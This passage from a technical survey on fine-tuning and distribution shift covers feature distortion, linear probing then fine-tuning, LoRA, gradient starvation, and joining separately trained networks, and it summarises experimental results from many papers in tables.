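Three shifts account for most of the average gap. Probing led by 24 points on DomainNet and by 18 points on both ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of objects) and ImageNet-A (photographs that earlier models misclassified). On the other seven shifts, it led by an average of just over one point. DomainNet is also unusual in that fine-tuning did worse than probing on its in-distribution data (84.5% against 89.4%), perhaps because the training set has only about 20,000 images.

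### Testing the explanation

Overfitting alone does not seem to explain why fine-tuning does worse than probing, since stopping at the right moment did not close the gap. Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution test data to pick the best stopping point and learning rate for each method, which a developer could not do in practice. Fine-tuning improved to 61.3%, while probing scored 67.1%.

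They also measured how far training moved the features of individual Living-17 images. Fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. LP-FT moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009.

The large difference between the two methods fits the theory well. The difference between the two kinds of image is in the predicted direction but small. In the linear model, features at right angles to the training data don't move at all, whereas in this experiment the out-of-distribution features moved 89% as far as the in-distribution features. New kinds of bear presumably share many features with the bears in the training set.

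Feature quality also mattered, as predicted. When Kumar and colleagues started from an older pretrained network with 10% lower ImageNet accuracy, fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted Living-17 images, while probing scored 66%.

### Shortcuts as well as distortion

Fine-tuning can fail because it distorts features, and also because the training data contain an easy shortcut. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) argue that a method has to deal with both problems.

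They tested this on Dominoes images with ten classes, each pairing a CIFAR-10 category with one digit. The photograph determined the label, and the digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. The test photographs came from STL. When they paired these photographs with random digits, accuracy was as follows:

| Method | 95% agreement | 99% agreement | 100% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
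| Linear probing | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| LP-FT | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |
| Training from scratch | 18.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |

The fine-tuned models scored 98% to 99% on the STL photographs when the digits still matched, which was higher than the probed models scored. So the new photographs alone did not make the fine-tuned models fail. They had learned to rely on the digits, even though the pretrained network could recognize the photographs.

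LP-FT did best at 95% agreement, where the training data contained some counterexamples. At 99% and 100%, the fine-tuning stage slightly increased the reliance on digits.

The linear model shows how a poor probe can cause this. The gradient for row j of B is 2e·vⱼxᵀ, so its size depends on vⱼ, the head's weight on feature j. If the probed head gives a harder feature zero weight, fine-tuning initially does not improve that feature. Trivedi and colleagues made the same point about deep networks and therefore tried to improve the probe.

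One of their methods trains the head to keep its predictions stable under small worst-case changes to the features. Another changes the features in whatever way makes the head least certain. The third averages several sparse heads. On Dominoes, all three raised LP-FT's accuracy by at least two points when the digits were random.

On CIFAR-10, the new probes raised LP-FT's average out-of-distribution accuracy from 86.8% to between 88.5% and 89.0%. The representations changed about as much as under ordinary LP-FT, so less distortion does not explain the gain. On Living-17 and DomainNet, the new probes made little difference.

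Trivedi and colleagues also found a task where a large change to the representation was useful. They measured change with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that equals 1 when two representations match apart from rotation and overall scale. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning changed the representation more than LP-FT did, reducing CKA with the pretrained network to 0.68 compared with 0.79. Full fine-tuning did better than LP-FT on CIFAR-10.1, on corrupted images, and at detecting images that belonged to none of the classes.

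LP-FT's lead on STL was only 0.4 points, compared with more than eight in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, so its advantage seems to depend on training details. To get good results on DomainNet and Living-17, Trivedi and colleagues had to use very small learning rates and freeze the statistics the network uses to rescale its features.

### From linear layers to Transformers

Real networks are not linear, so later theorists have looked for approximations that cover them. A common one is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which treats a network as linear in its weights θ near their starting values θ₀:

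f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) applies this to Transformers and gives two reasons why LP-FT distorts features less. First, predictions are already close to optimal after probing, so the remaining error is small and changes the features little. Second, probing increases the norm ‖v‖ of the head's weights, and the features need to move only δ/‖v‖ to change the output by δ. The paper also extends the analysis to low-rank adapters.

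The approximation is only useful if the weights stay near θ₀. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and Soltanalian, 2026) adds an explicit penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights, and shows that training then behaves like learning with the NTK and that the strength of the penalty determines how accurate the approximation is.

Ordinary fine-tuning with a new head remains harder to analyze. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) points out that existing results do not directly cover this combination of pretrained and random weights.

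### Does the pattern hold for CLIP in 2026?

The pattern still holds, but again only when the pretrained features suit the task. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) studied a CLIP vision transformer. CLIP can classify images without further training (zero-shot classification) by comparing each image with captions such as "a photo of a dog".

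Plain fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced CKA with the original representation to 0.40. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes a representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. With a dictionary learned from the original model, only 19% of the original features remained after fine-tuning. That figure probably overstates the loss of information, because the dictionary can miss information that is still present in rotated form. But CKA, which ignores rotation, also indicates a large change.

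| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 77.7% | 50.0% | 48.3% | 61.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 49.1% | 71.7% |
| Fine-tuning with an L2 penalty | 82.8% | 78.6% | 52.4% | 53.1% | 73.9% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 78.5% | 52.6% | 53.4% | 73.9% |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but reduced it on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. An L2 penalty on changes to each image's representation eliminated these drops and also improved results on ImageNet itself.

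SAE-FT, which Morelli and colleagues introduced, penalizes a model for using dictionary features that the pretrained model did not use for the same image. It averaged 64.6% on the four shifted datasets, compared with 64.5% for the L2 penalty and 64.4% for averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones. Most of the benefit seems to come from simply limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model.

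Kumar and colleagues had measured much lower accuracies after fine-tuning a CLIP model of the same size, with 52.4% on ImageNet-R and 27.8% on ImageNet-A. The starting head may partly explain the difference, because Kumar and colleagues used a random one, while Morelli and colleagues describe a procedure that starts from CLIP's zero-shot classifier. According to the theory, a better starting head should reduce distortion, but in this case the representation still did not stay close to the original.

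Two other datasets, iWildCam (wildlife camera images) and FMoW (satellite images), show what happens when pretraining fits the task poorly. Performance on shifted data is measured on iWildCam by a score that weights all species equally, and on FMoW by accuracy on the worst region.

| Method | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuning with an L2 penalty | 34.7 | 42.8 |
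| SAE-FT | 38.1 | 42.8 |

Here fine-tuning at least doubled the out-of-distribution score. On iWildCam, fine-tuning with the L2 penalty did slightly worse than fine-tuning without it, so staying close to the pretrained representation did not help there. The baseline in both tables is a zero-shot classifier, and a linear probe fitted on the task's own labels would probably be a stronger one.

### Training fewer parameters

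Another way to limit change is to train fewer weights. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a weight matrix W and adds a trained term s·PQ to it, where s is a fixed scale, P has few columns and Q has few rows. This limits the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change, but not the size of the change or which features it affects.

Training even fewer weights can work well. In *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) choose individual weights to train in a CLIP vision transformer.

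1. Take data from several training domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and compute the gradient of the loss for each domain at the pretrained weights. Consider only one linear layer in each of the later blocks.
2. Keep the weights whose gradients are among the largest in every domain.
3. Discard those whose gradients differ more than average between domains.
4. Train the remaining weights and freeze the rest of the pretrained network.

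This method averaged 76.4% on the five datasets of the DomainBed benchmark, each tested on domains absent from training, while full fine-tuning averaged 72.2%. The next table compares it with other methods on three of the datasets.

| Method | Pretrained weights changed or added | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 86 million | 85.0% |
| Adapter (small added layers) | 160,000 | 81.6% |
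| LoRA | 150,000 | 87.4% |
| Joint Parameter Selection | 2,200 | 88.2% |

LoRA beat full fine-tuning, but adapters of about the same size did worse, so the number of trained weights can't fully explain the results. Pan and colleagues used the best of several layer settings for their own method on each dataset, which may account for some of its 0.8-point lead over LoRA.

They offer a theoretical reason for training few weights. In simplified form, their bound on the error in new domains contains the term

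β² / ((C + 2(1 − ρ))n),

where ρ is the share of weights trained, C is the smallest gradient among them, n is the number of training examples and β is a constant. A smaller ρ makes the term smaller. But on the OfficeHome dataset, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 84.5% when they reduced ρ from 1% to 0.01%. Over that range, 2(1 − ρ) only goes from 1.98 to 2.00. Within this bound, the gain would have to come from choosing weights with larger gradients or more consistent ones across domains.

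Restricting training to the right parameters also helped in a small theoretical model of in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026), a simplified Transformer adapted to one linear regression task and was then tested on the opposite task, with all the coefficients reversed. Training only the value matrix, which determines what information attention passes on, gave the lowest error on the opposite task. Training all the parameters, with an extra loss meant to preserve in-context learning, gave low error on the original task but higher error on the opposite one.

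*VeFA* (Wang, Gu and Huang, 2025) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a lightweight transformation of the features. In the paper's experiments, this method matched LoRA on the tasks it was trained for and was consistently more robust. Robustness here means that training on one dataset does not lower accuracy on others, so the result is mainly about forgetting.

### LoRA is not automatically more robust

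A controlled test on language models found no robustness advantage for LoRA. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a matched pair of models, each with about 400 million parameters, to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. One was an encoder, which reads a prompt in both directions, and the other was a decoder, which reads it from left to right. WildJailbreak contains artificial prompts, many written to get around safeguards, and ToxicChat contains prompts from real users. The last column of the table shows how often a model flagged harmless prompts that looked harmful, and the other columns show accuracy averaged over the two classes.

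| Model and method | In-distribution | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% |
| Encoder, full fine-tuning | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% |
| Decoder, LoRA | 78.0% | 54.5% | 75.4% | 61.7% |
| Decoder, full fine-tuning | 80.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 53.3% |

Full fine-tuning did better in every column, but LoRA's learning rate was too high. When the researchers tuned both rates for the encoder, the in-distribution scores were nearly equal, at 84.4% for LoRA and 84.1% for full fine-tuning. The shifted scores in the table come from the original rates, so they don't prove that full fine-tuning is more robust in general.

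The output the model was trained to write mattered more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. When the decoder learned to give a one-sentence reason after its verdict, LoRA's accuracy on WildJailbreak rose from 55.7% to 69.0%, and full fine-tuning reached 68.7%.

This experiment is also a weak test of feature distortion, because both 400-million-parameter models classified prompts at about chance level before training, and none of the trained models had a frozen backbone for comparison. The experiment does show that a developer can't assume LoRA protects out-of-distribution accuracy.

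### When are the pretrained features good enough?

Feature distortion matters most when pretraining has produced good features, but standard measures may not show whether it has. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) trained 278 small Transformers that differed only in their random starting weights and data order. The models learned from statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never saw the cities' coordinates.

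Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each connect a pair of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The out-of-distribution test examples mixed cities from the two groups.

The pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, yet accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. In-distribution accuracy was also a poor predictor. The median model scored 89%, and many models with high scores failed on mixed examples. Models whose weights changed more during fine-tuning tended to generalize worse, as feature distortion predicts, but the correlation was −0.40, so weight change explains only about 16% of the variation in generalization.

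To test whether the representation was the cause, the researchers gave some models the true coordinates of each city as an additional internal signal. Accuracy on mixed examples rose from 17% to 90%. Coordinates assigned to the cities at random left accuracy at 17%.

They then limited how quickly the representation could change during fine-tuning. Models with good representations still learned the task and generalized, while models with poor ones could no longer fit even the training distribution well. Under plain fine-tuning, those models had reached high in-distribution accuracy by reshaping their representations. So a penalty on change can help by protecting good features, but the pretrained model must already have them.

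Two language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, gave similar results. Each has ten public versions that differ only in random seed. The task was to combine two facts, such as the city where an invented person lives and the country that city is in. For the weakest version of Pythia-160M, plain fine-tuning gave 22.2% accuracy on new combinations. Keeping the representation close to its starting point gave 24.4% to 29.1%, and pulling a deep layer's representation toward that of a stronger version gave 40.3%.

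Fine-tuning may also fail to build a connection that was missing from pretraining. Yang and Park pretrained some of the city models without any statements linking the Americas to the rest of the world. When they added those statements in fine-tuning, accuracy on the mixed angle task reached only 11%. Accuracy rose well above chance when they copied the representation of a model that had seen both groups together.

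## Why does a single training run leave out features that would help elsewhere?

Yang and Park's results suggest that protecting a pretrained representation helps only if it already contains the features the new task needs. A single training run often leaves some of them out. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2023) trace this to the training objective, which rewards a feature only if it adds something to the features already learned.

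One argument is that a model facing changing tasks and distributions needs a rich representation, one with more features than the training task requires, including redundant ones.

### Information that a linear head can use

To compare representations, Zhang and Bottou use the lowest expected loss that any linear head can reach with a representation Φ on data from a distribution P:

C\*_P(Φ) = min over w of E[ℓ(w·Φ(x), y)] for (x, y) drawn from P.

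Joining two representations means putting their features into one long list, written Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂. This can never raise the lowest loss, because the head can give the added features zero weight. Φ₁ contains information that Φ₂ lacks if

C\*_P(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) < C\*_P(Φ₂).

If each representation alone does as well as the two together, they carry equivalent information.

This definition of "information" includes only what a linear head can use, so it is narrower than the one in information theory. In the information-theoretic sense, the raw pixels contain all of an image's information about its label, but a linear head can use little of it.

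Suppose two training runs both reach the lowest loss that any representation allows on P. Joining their representations can't raise that loss, and can't lower it because it is already at its minimum. The two representations therefore carry equivalent information on P, even if they contain different features. Averaging the predictions of their best heads doesn't lower the loss either. With a convex loss such as the logistic loss, the loss of the averaged predictions is at most the mean of the two heads' losses, which is already the minimum.

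The proof depends on P, so its guarantee doesn't extend to other distributions. In the toy version of Waterbirds, plumage (c) and beak shape (r) both match the label in every training image. One run could learn only c and another only r, and either could reach a training loss close to 0. In a dim forest where c is right only half the time, the best head on c alone has a loss of log 2, or 0.693 per image, which is no better than guessing. Joining the two representations brings the loss back close to 0.

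### Gradient starvation

Two training runs can learn different features, but a single run may not learn both. This is partly because the gradient shrinks once any feature predicts the label well, which leaves less signal for learning the other.

Let m = y·f(x) be the score toward the correct class, with y = ±1. The slope of the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)) has size 1/(1 + e^m), and this factor multiplies the gradient of every weight in the network. The factor falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller, once the network has learned to use plumage and m has reached 5. The weights that compute beak shape then hardly change, even though beak shape predicts the label perfectly.

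*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect, in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition. If sᵢ is the strength of feature i in the training data and zⱼ is the trained network's response to feature j, then feature i starves feature j when

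dzⱼ / d(sᵢ²) < 0.

Making one feature stronger can weaken the network's response to another. This has been proved for a linearized network when the two features have unequal strengths and occur partly in the same examples.

They also showed this effect in a two-dimensional example. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a small network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. After they shifted the points slightly, a straight line could separate the classes by a narrow margin, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

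As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the squared scores, (λ/2) Σᵢ f(xᵢ)². This limits how far one feature can push the scores, so the gradient for other features stays larger. On a version of Colored MNIST where color agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images, the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. A network trained on gray digits reached 73.0%.

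The penalty did not remove the color feature. When the researchers showed the networks blank colored squares, the predictions of the network trained with the penalty followed color as consistently as those of the network trained without it. The penalized network had also learned the digits' shapes, which outweighed color on normal images. However, the researchers chose the settings using the test environment, so the result is better evidence about the mechanism than about how well the method would work in practice.

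Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the strongest feature is as reliable in the test data as in the training data, neglecting weaker ones may protect a network from overfitting. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest this as one reason networks generalize well in-distribution.

### Sparsity and weight decay

Other effects can remove a redundant feature that the network has already learned, whereas starvation keeps such a feature from growing. One of these effects comes from the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training algorithm, which estimates each step from a few examples. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) studied training with large steps in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*. The training loss soon stops falling, because each step overshoots, but the network keeps changing. The researchers conjecture that the noise shrinks whatever the network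 does not need to fit the data. Earlier theory supports this for very simple linear networks.

In deep networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the average share of a layer's units that are active and distinct, counting units with a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. Near the end of a 100-layer image network, this share was typically 50% to 60% after training with small steps and 10% to 20% after training with larger ones. Larger steps also gave better test accuracy, but the researchers leave open whether this sparsity was the cause.

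Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favors spreading weight across redundant features in the last layer. If two identical features need weights that add up to 2, the squares of 1 and 1 sum to 2, while the squares of 2 and 0 sum to 4. But the inner layers also need weights to compute the second feature, and those weights add to the penalty without lowering the loss. Yang, Zhang and Bottou therefore expect weight decay to spread weight over the available features in the last layer and, in the inner layers, to prune features that are slow to help (*These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, 2025).

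Zhang and Bottou tested how weight decay affects transfer. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, then froze it and trained a new head for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. They also transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. They never applied weight decay to the new heads.

| Training and test | Without decay | With decay |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original head | 91.4% | 94.9% |
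| CIFAR-10 features, new head for CIFAR-100 | 49.7% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-100, original head | 70.4% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-100 features, new head for CIFAR-10 | 78.9% | 75.9% |

Weight decay improved accuracy on the original task but reduced it after transfer, both from ten classes to a hundred and from a hundred to ten. The drop was much larger from ten to a hundred, presumably because telling ten classes apart requires fewer features.

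The test doesn't show whether decay deleted the missing features or made some of them too small for gradient descent to use well in the new head, as in the whitening experiments of Holstege and colleagues. Either way, the setting that looked best on the training task transferred worse.

### Does broader pretraining data solve the problem?

An obvious response is to include the new task in the pretraining data. Yang and colleagues constructed an example where this is not enough. It has two features and four kinds of data point:

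| Point | φ₁ | φ₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 | positive |
| B | −1 | 0 | positive |
| C | 0 | +1 | negative |
| D | 0 | −1 | negative |

No straight line separates A and B from C and D, so the best linear classifier misclassifies only the rarest kind of point. If B is the rarest, the rule "positive if φ₁ is above 0.5" is optimal and uses only φ₁. A network biased toward sparse features can therefore leave out φ₂.

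One of the tasks in the pretraining mixture contains only A, B and C, with C making up half the examples. A head that uses φ₂ solves this task perfectly. With φ₁ alone, C lies between A and B, so the best threshold classifies 75% of the examples correctly. The pretraining data included this task, but the resulting representation lacks φ₂, which the task requires.

The example assumes that the network can't fit the whole mixture. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network with no training error on the mixture would have to learn both features, but they argue that real pretraining on broad data usually leaves some error, especially on the rarer parts of the data.

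They also cite the Dominoes experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues. At 99% correlation, networks trained on biased data and then given a retrained head scored 3 points lower on clothes and 9 points lower on cars and trucks than networks trained directly on balanced data, apparently because they had not learned some of the core features during biased training.

Their other example is a 2025 genomics comparison by Xu and colleagues. Small networks trained separately on each task averaged 0.761, while the best pretrained model scored 0.725. The pretrained models had up to 2.5 billion parameters. But the two kinds of model also differ in design, so missing features are only one possible explanation.

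### Joining networks that differ only in their random seed

If one run keeps only some of the useful features, several runs should together keep more. To test this, Zhang and Bottou trained separate ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then froze the networks, concatenated their final features and fitted a single linear head for each new task.

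The comparison networks were a ResNet-50 with every layer four times as wide, and four ResNet-50s trained as one network with a shared head. The new tasks were CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist, a dataset of photographs of many plant and animal species. The feature counts in the table are based on the 2,048 features of a standard ResNet-50.

| Network | Parameters | Features | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
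|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 24 million | 2,048 | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 million | 8,192 | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained as one | 94 million | 8,192 | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately | 94 million | 8,192 | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
| Ten ResNet-50s, trained separately | 235 million | 20,480 | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

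Ten joined networks with fewer parameters than the wide one matched it on ImageNet and beat it by 11 points on iNaturalist. As the theory predicts, the two representations carry nearly equivalent information about ImageNet, but not about other tasks.

The ten joined networks give the head more features than the wide network does, which could be an advantage in itself. But four joined networks, which have as many features as the wide one and a quarter of its parameters, still scored about eight points higher on iNaturalist. Deeper networks gave similar results, and Yunis (2026) observed the same effect when repeating the comparison in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*.

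### The same architecture trained as one network

The four ResNet-50s trained as one network scored lower on all the tasks than the four trained separately, despite having the same architecture. To see why, Zhang and Bottou fitted a separate ImageNet head on each of the four parts. Only one part did well on its own, reaching 74.3% accuracy, while the others reached 9.3%, 1.0% and 0.4%.

Gradient starvation is a natural explanation. The four parts share one loss, so once one of them classifies an image well, the gradient from that image shrinks for all of them. Separate training gives each part its own loss, so each has to learn enough features to classify ImageNet images on its own.

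It is less clear why the jointly trained network still beat a single ResNet-50 by four points on iNaturalist. Either the three weak parts contained features useful for recognizing species, or joint training changed the features of the strong one. Zhang and Bottou did not test the parts separately on iNaturalist.

### Features that appear and disappear within one run

A single training run may leave out a feature because it never learns that feature, or because it learns the feature and later loses it. Zhang and Bottou looked for the second case by training a ResNet-18 with a large step size and saving five snapshots at regular intervals. They tested the features on new bird species, with five species to distinguish and one labeled photograph of each.

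The best snapshot scored 59.7%, and the five snapshots joined scored 72.6%. Size alone can't explain the gain, since a single ResNet-18 trained to reproduce the outputs of all five snapshots scored 68.4%. Zhang and Bottou conclude that the network learned diverse features during the run and then lost them.

That conclusion is plausible, but part of the gain may come from reducing noise. Large steps leave random errors in each snapshot, and combining five snapshots averages some of them out. The best snapshot also scored below an ordinary ResNet-18 trained with another optimizer, which reached 63.4%.

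### Fine-tuning in two stages

All the tests so far froze the features. When Zhang and Bottou instead fine-tuned the joined networks as one network, most of the advantage disappeared. They therefore proposed two-stage fine-tuning:

1. Pretrain several networks separately.
2. Fine-tune each one separately on the new task, with its own head.
3. Freeze them all, join their features, and train one final linear head.

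| Network | iNaturalist, ordinary | iNaturalist, two-stage | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 64.2% | | 85.6% | |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 67.0% | | 88.0% | |
| Four ResNet-50s, joined | 64.5% | 68.4% | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| Ten ResNet-50s, joined | 64.4% | 69.1% | 86.7% | 88.5% |

Every network did much better with fine-tuning than with a new head on frozen features. But with ordinary fine-tuning, ten joined networks were no better on iNaturalist than one. With two-stage fine-tuning, they scored almost five points higher than the single network and two points higher than the wide one.

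Zhang and Bottou argue that ordinary fine-tuning impoverishes the representation just as pretraining does, because it is also a single training run with one loss. They did not measure which features disappeared. As they point out, fine-tuning several networks separately should impoverish each one too. But different networks can lose different features, and the final head receives the remaining features from all of them.

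Zhang and Bottou gave a single ResNet-50 a rich representation by training it to reproduce the outputs of five others. After ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 64.2% on iNaturalist, the same as a normal ResNet-50. If fine-tuning discards the extra features, collecting them during pretraining is not enough.

### Self-supervised pretraining

Self-supervised training uses no labels. It typically trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image, with a loss term or design feature that stops all images from getting the same representation. The network tends to learn more features this way than a classification loss requires, so joining networks should help less.

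Zhang and Bottou joined five ResNet-50s trained with SwAV, a self-supervised method, and compared them with a single SwAV network five times as wide. The joined networks scored 49.1% on iNaturalist and the wide one 48.1%, while the wide network was slightly ahead on CIFAR-100. The joined networks achieved these similar results with far fewer parameters, 118 million compared with 586 million.

SEER is a family of networks trained on a billion Instagram images. Two-stage fine-tuning of four joined SEER networks reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet with 2.3 billion parameters, while the largest SEER network reached 85.8% with 10 billion.

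One self-supervised result does not fit the argument. Four ResNet-18s trained as one network on CIFAR-10 with SimSiam, another method without labels, scored 64.4% on CIFAR-100 after a new head was fitted. Four trained separately scored 63.1%. With two networks, however, separate training was ahead by almost four points. The harm from joint training may therefore depend on the objective, and a loss that explicitly works against collapse may cause less of it.

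### A new hospital

The experiments so far test transfer to new tasks. Zhang and Bottou tested a shift in which the labels stay the same, using Camelyon17, the tumor benchmark with slides from different hospitals. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on slides from three hospitals, joined the frozen features, fitted a linear head by ERM, and tested it on another hospital. They chose settings using only the training hospitals.

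| Features | Accuracy at the new hospital | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 66.6% | 9.8 |
| Two networks, joined | 74.3% | 8.0 |
| Five networks, joined | 75.0% | 2.7 |
| Twenty networks, joined | 76.5% | 0.5 |

Joining networks raised the average and made the results much more stable. The single-network average has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the true gain could be well below ten points. The experiment also did not include a single network of matching size for comparison. Bonsai, a method designed to find different features, reached 78.2%, so changing the seed is probably not the best way to get diversity.

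### Is this only an ensemble effect?

Averaging the predictions of several networks often improves accuracy, even without distribution shift. A skeptic could say that joining representations is just another way to build an ensemble.

Two-stage fine-tuning works mostly like averaging the scores of several fine-tuned networks. Zhang and Bottou initialize the final head with the networks' separate heads, divided by the number of networks, so it starts by producing the exact average of the networks' scores. They then train it for one pass over the data with a very small learning rate. Ordinary ensembles of the fine-tuned networks did almost as well.

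An ensemble improves on its members only if they make different errors, so calling the gain an ensemble effect doesn't explain why those errors differ. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) attribute the differences to which features each member learns. In their model, each class has two features, such as the wheels and headlights of a car. Both appear in 80% of the images, and each appears alone in another 10%.

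A network quickly learns one of a class's two features, depending on its random starting weights. That feature is enough to classify 90% of the training images, so their gradients shrink. The other 10% are too few for the network to learn the second feature from, so it memorizes them. It ends with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy. With ten networks, the chance that all of them learn the same feature of a class is only 1 in 512, so the ensemble almost certainly has both features.

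Allen-Zhu and Li also compared ways of combining ten ResNet-34s on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network | 71.7% |
| Ten trained separately, predictions averaged | 76.9% |
| Ten trained as one network | 68.9% |
| One network trained to reproduce the ensemble's outputs | 73.7% |

Training the ten together as one network gave worse results than using a single network, which agrees with Zhang and Bottou's joint-training test. The last row suggests that one network can hold more features than it learns from the labels alone. Zhang and Bottou found the same in the bird test with one labeled photograph per species. A single ResNet-18 trained to reproduce five separately trained ones scored 71.0% without any averaging at test time, while an ordinary one scored 63.4%.

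The gains Allen-Zhu and Li report are in-distribution, where Zhang and Bottou's theorem predicts none. The theorem assumes that training reaches the lowest possible expected loss, but a network that memorizes a tenth of its training images does not reach it. On ImageNet, joining networks gave almost no gain over a large enough single network, while on iNaturalist the gain remained large. Missing features would produce that difference, but it is not clear that averaging out errors would.

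The ten ResNet-50s together probably took less computation to train than the wide network, because making every layer four times as wide multiplies the computation in each training step by about 16. The objection that ten networks take ten times as much training as one therefore has little force in this comparison.

Yang and colleagues limited training compute by dividing a fixed total of 400,000 training steps among several ResNet-50s. They compared these with a single ResNet-50 trained for 450,000 steps.

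| Networks joined | Steps per network | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 78.4% | 33.7% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 200,000 | 78.5% | 40.4% | 74.2% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 78.3% | 42.9% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 80,000 | 77.8% | 46.2% | 77.1% |

Five briefly trained networks, joined together, scored 12.5 points higher than the fully trained baseline on iNaturalist and 0.6 points lower on ImageNet. The benefit therefore requires a larger model but no extra pretraining. The joined networks have five times as many parameters and features as the baseline and take about five times as much compute to run.

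The experiment also uses more networks and trains each one for less time. If long training prunes redundant features, stopping early might improve transfer even for one network. Yang and colleagues do not report how well a single ResNet-50 transfers after 80,000 steps, a result that would show how much of the gain comes from stopping early.

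## How can fine-tuning be made to keep using many features?

Joining separately trained networks gives the last layer more features, but the joined model takes several times as much compute to run. Most developers instead start from one large pretrained model that somebody else built. They need a way to fine-tune that model so that its predictions depend on many of its features, not just the few that fit the training data fastest.

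### Three distributions

*Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* (Zhang and Bottou, 2024) describes this situation with three distributions. Someone pretrains a model on a large general dataset, a developer fine-tunes it on a smaller dataset for a particular task, and users apply it to the same task on data from a third distribution. Tests of transfer to a new task usually involve only the first two.

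The standard test of this kind is DomainBed, a collection of image datasets that each contain several domains. One dataset, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. Researchers fine-tune an ImageNet model on three of the domains, test it on the fourth, and average the results over all four choices of test domain.

An example adapted from Zhang and Bottou shows why it matters how many features a model uses. Suppose ten features each predict the label perfectly in the fine-tuning data, with a value of 1 for the correct class. One head puts a weight of 10 on a single feature, and another puts a weight of 1 on each of the ten. The table gives each head's score toward the correct class.

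| What happens to the first head's feature in the test data | One feature in use | Ten features in use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| It is missing (value 0) | 0 | 9 |
| It points to the wrong class (value −1) | −10 | 8 |

The two heads perform equally well on the fine-tuning data. When the first head's only feature is missing, that head does no better than chance, while the second loses a tenth of its margin. The second head still gives the right answer if any four of its ten features point to the wrong one. But this protection depends on the features failing separately. If all ten reflect the background, a single new background can reverse all of them.

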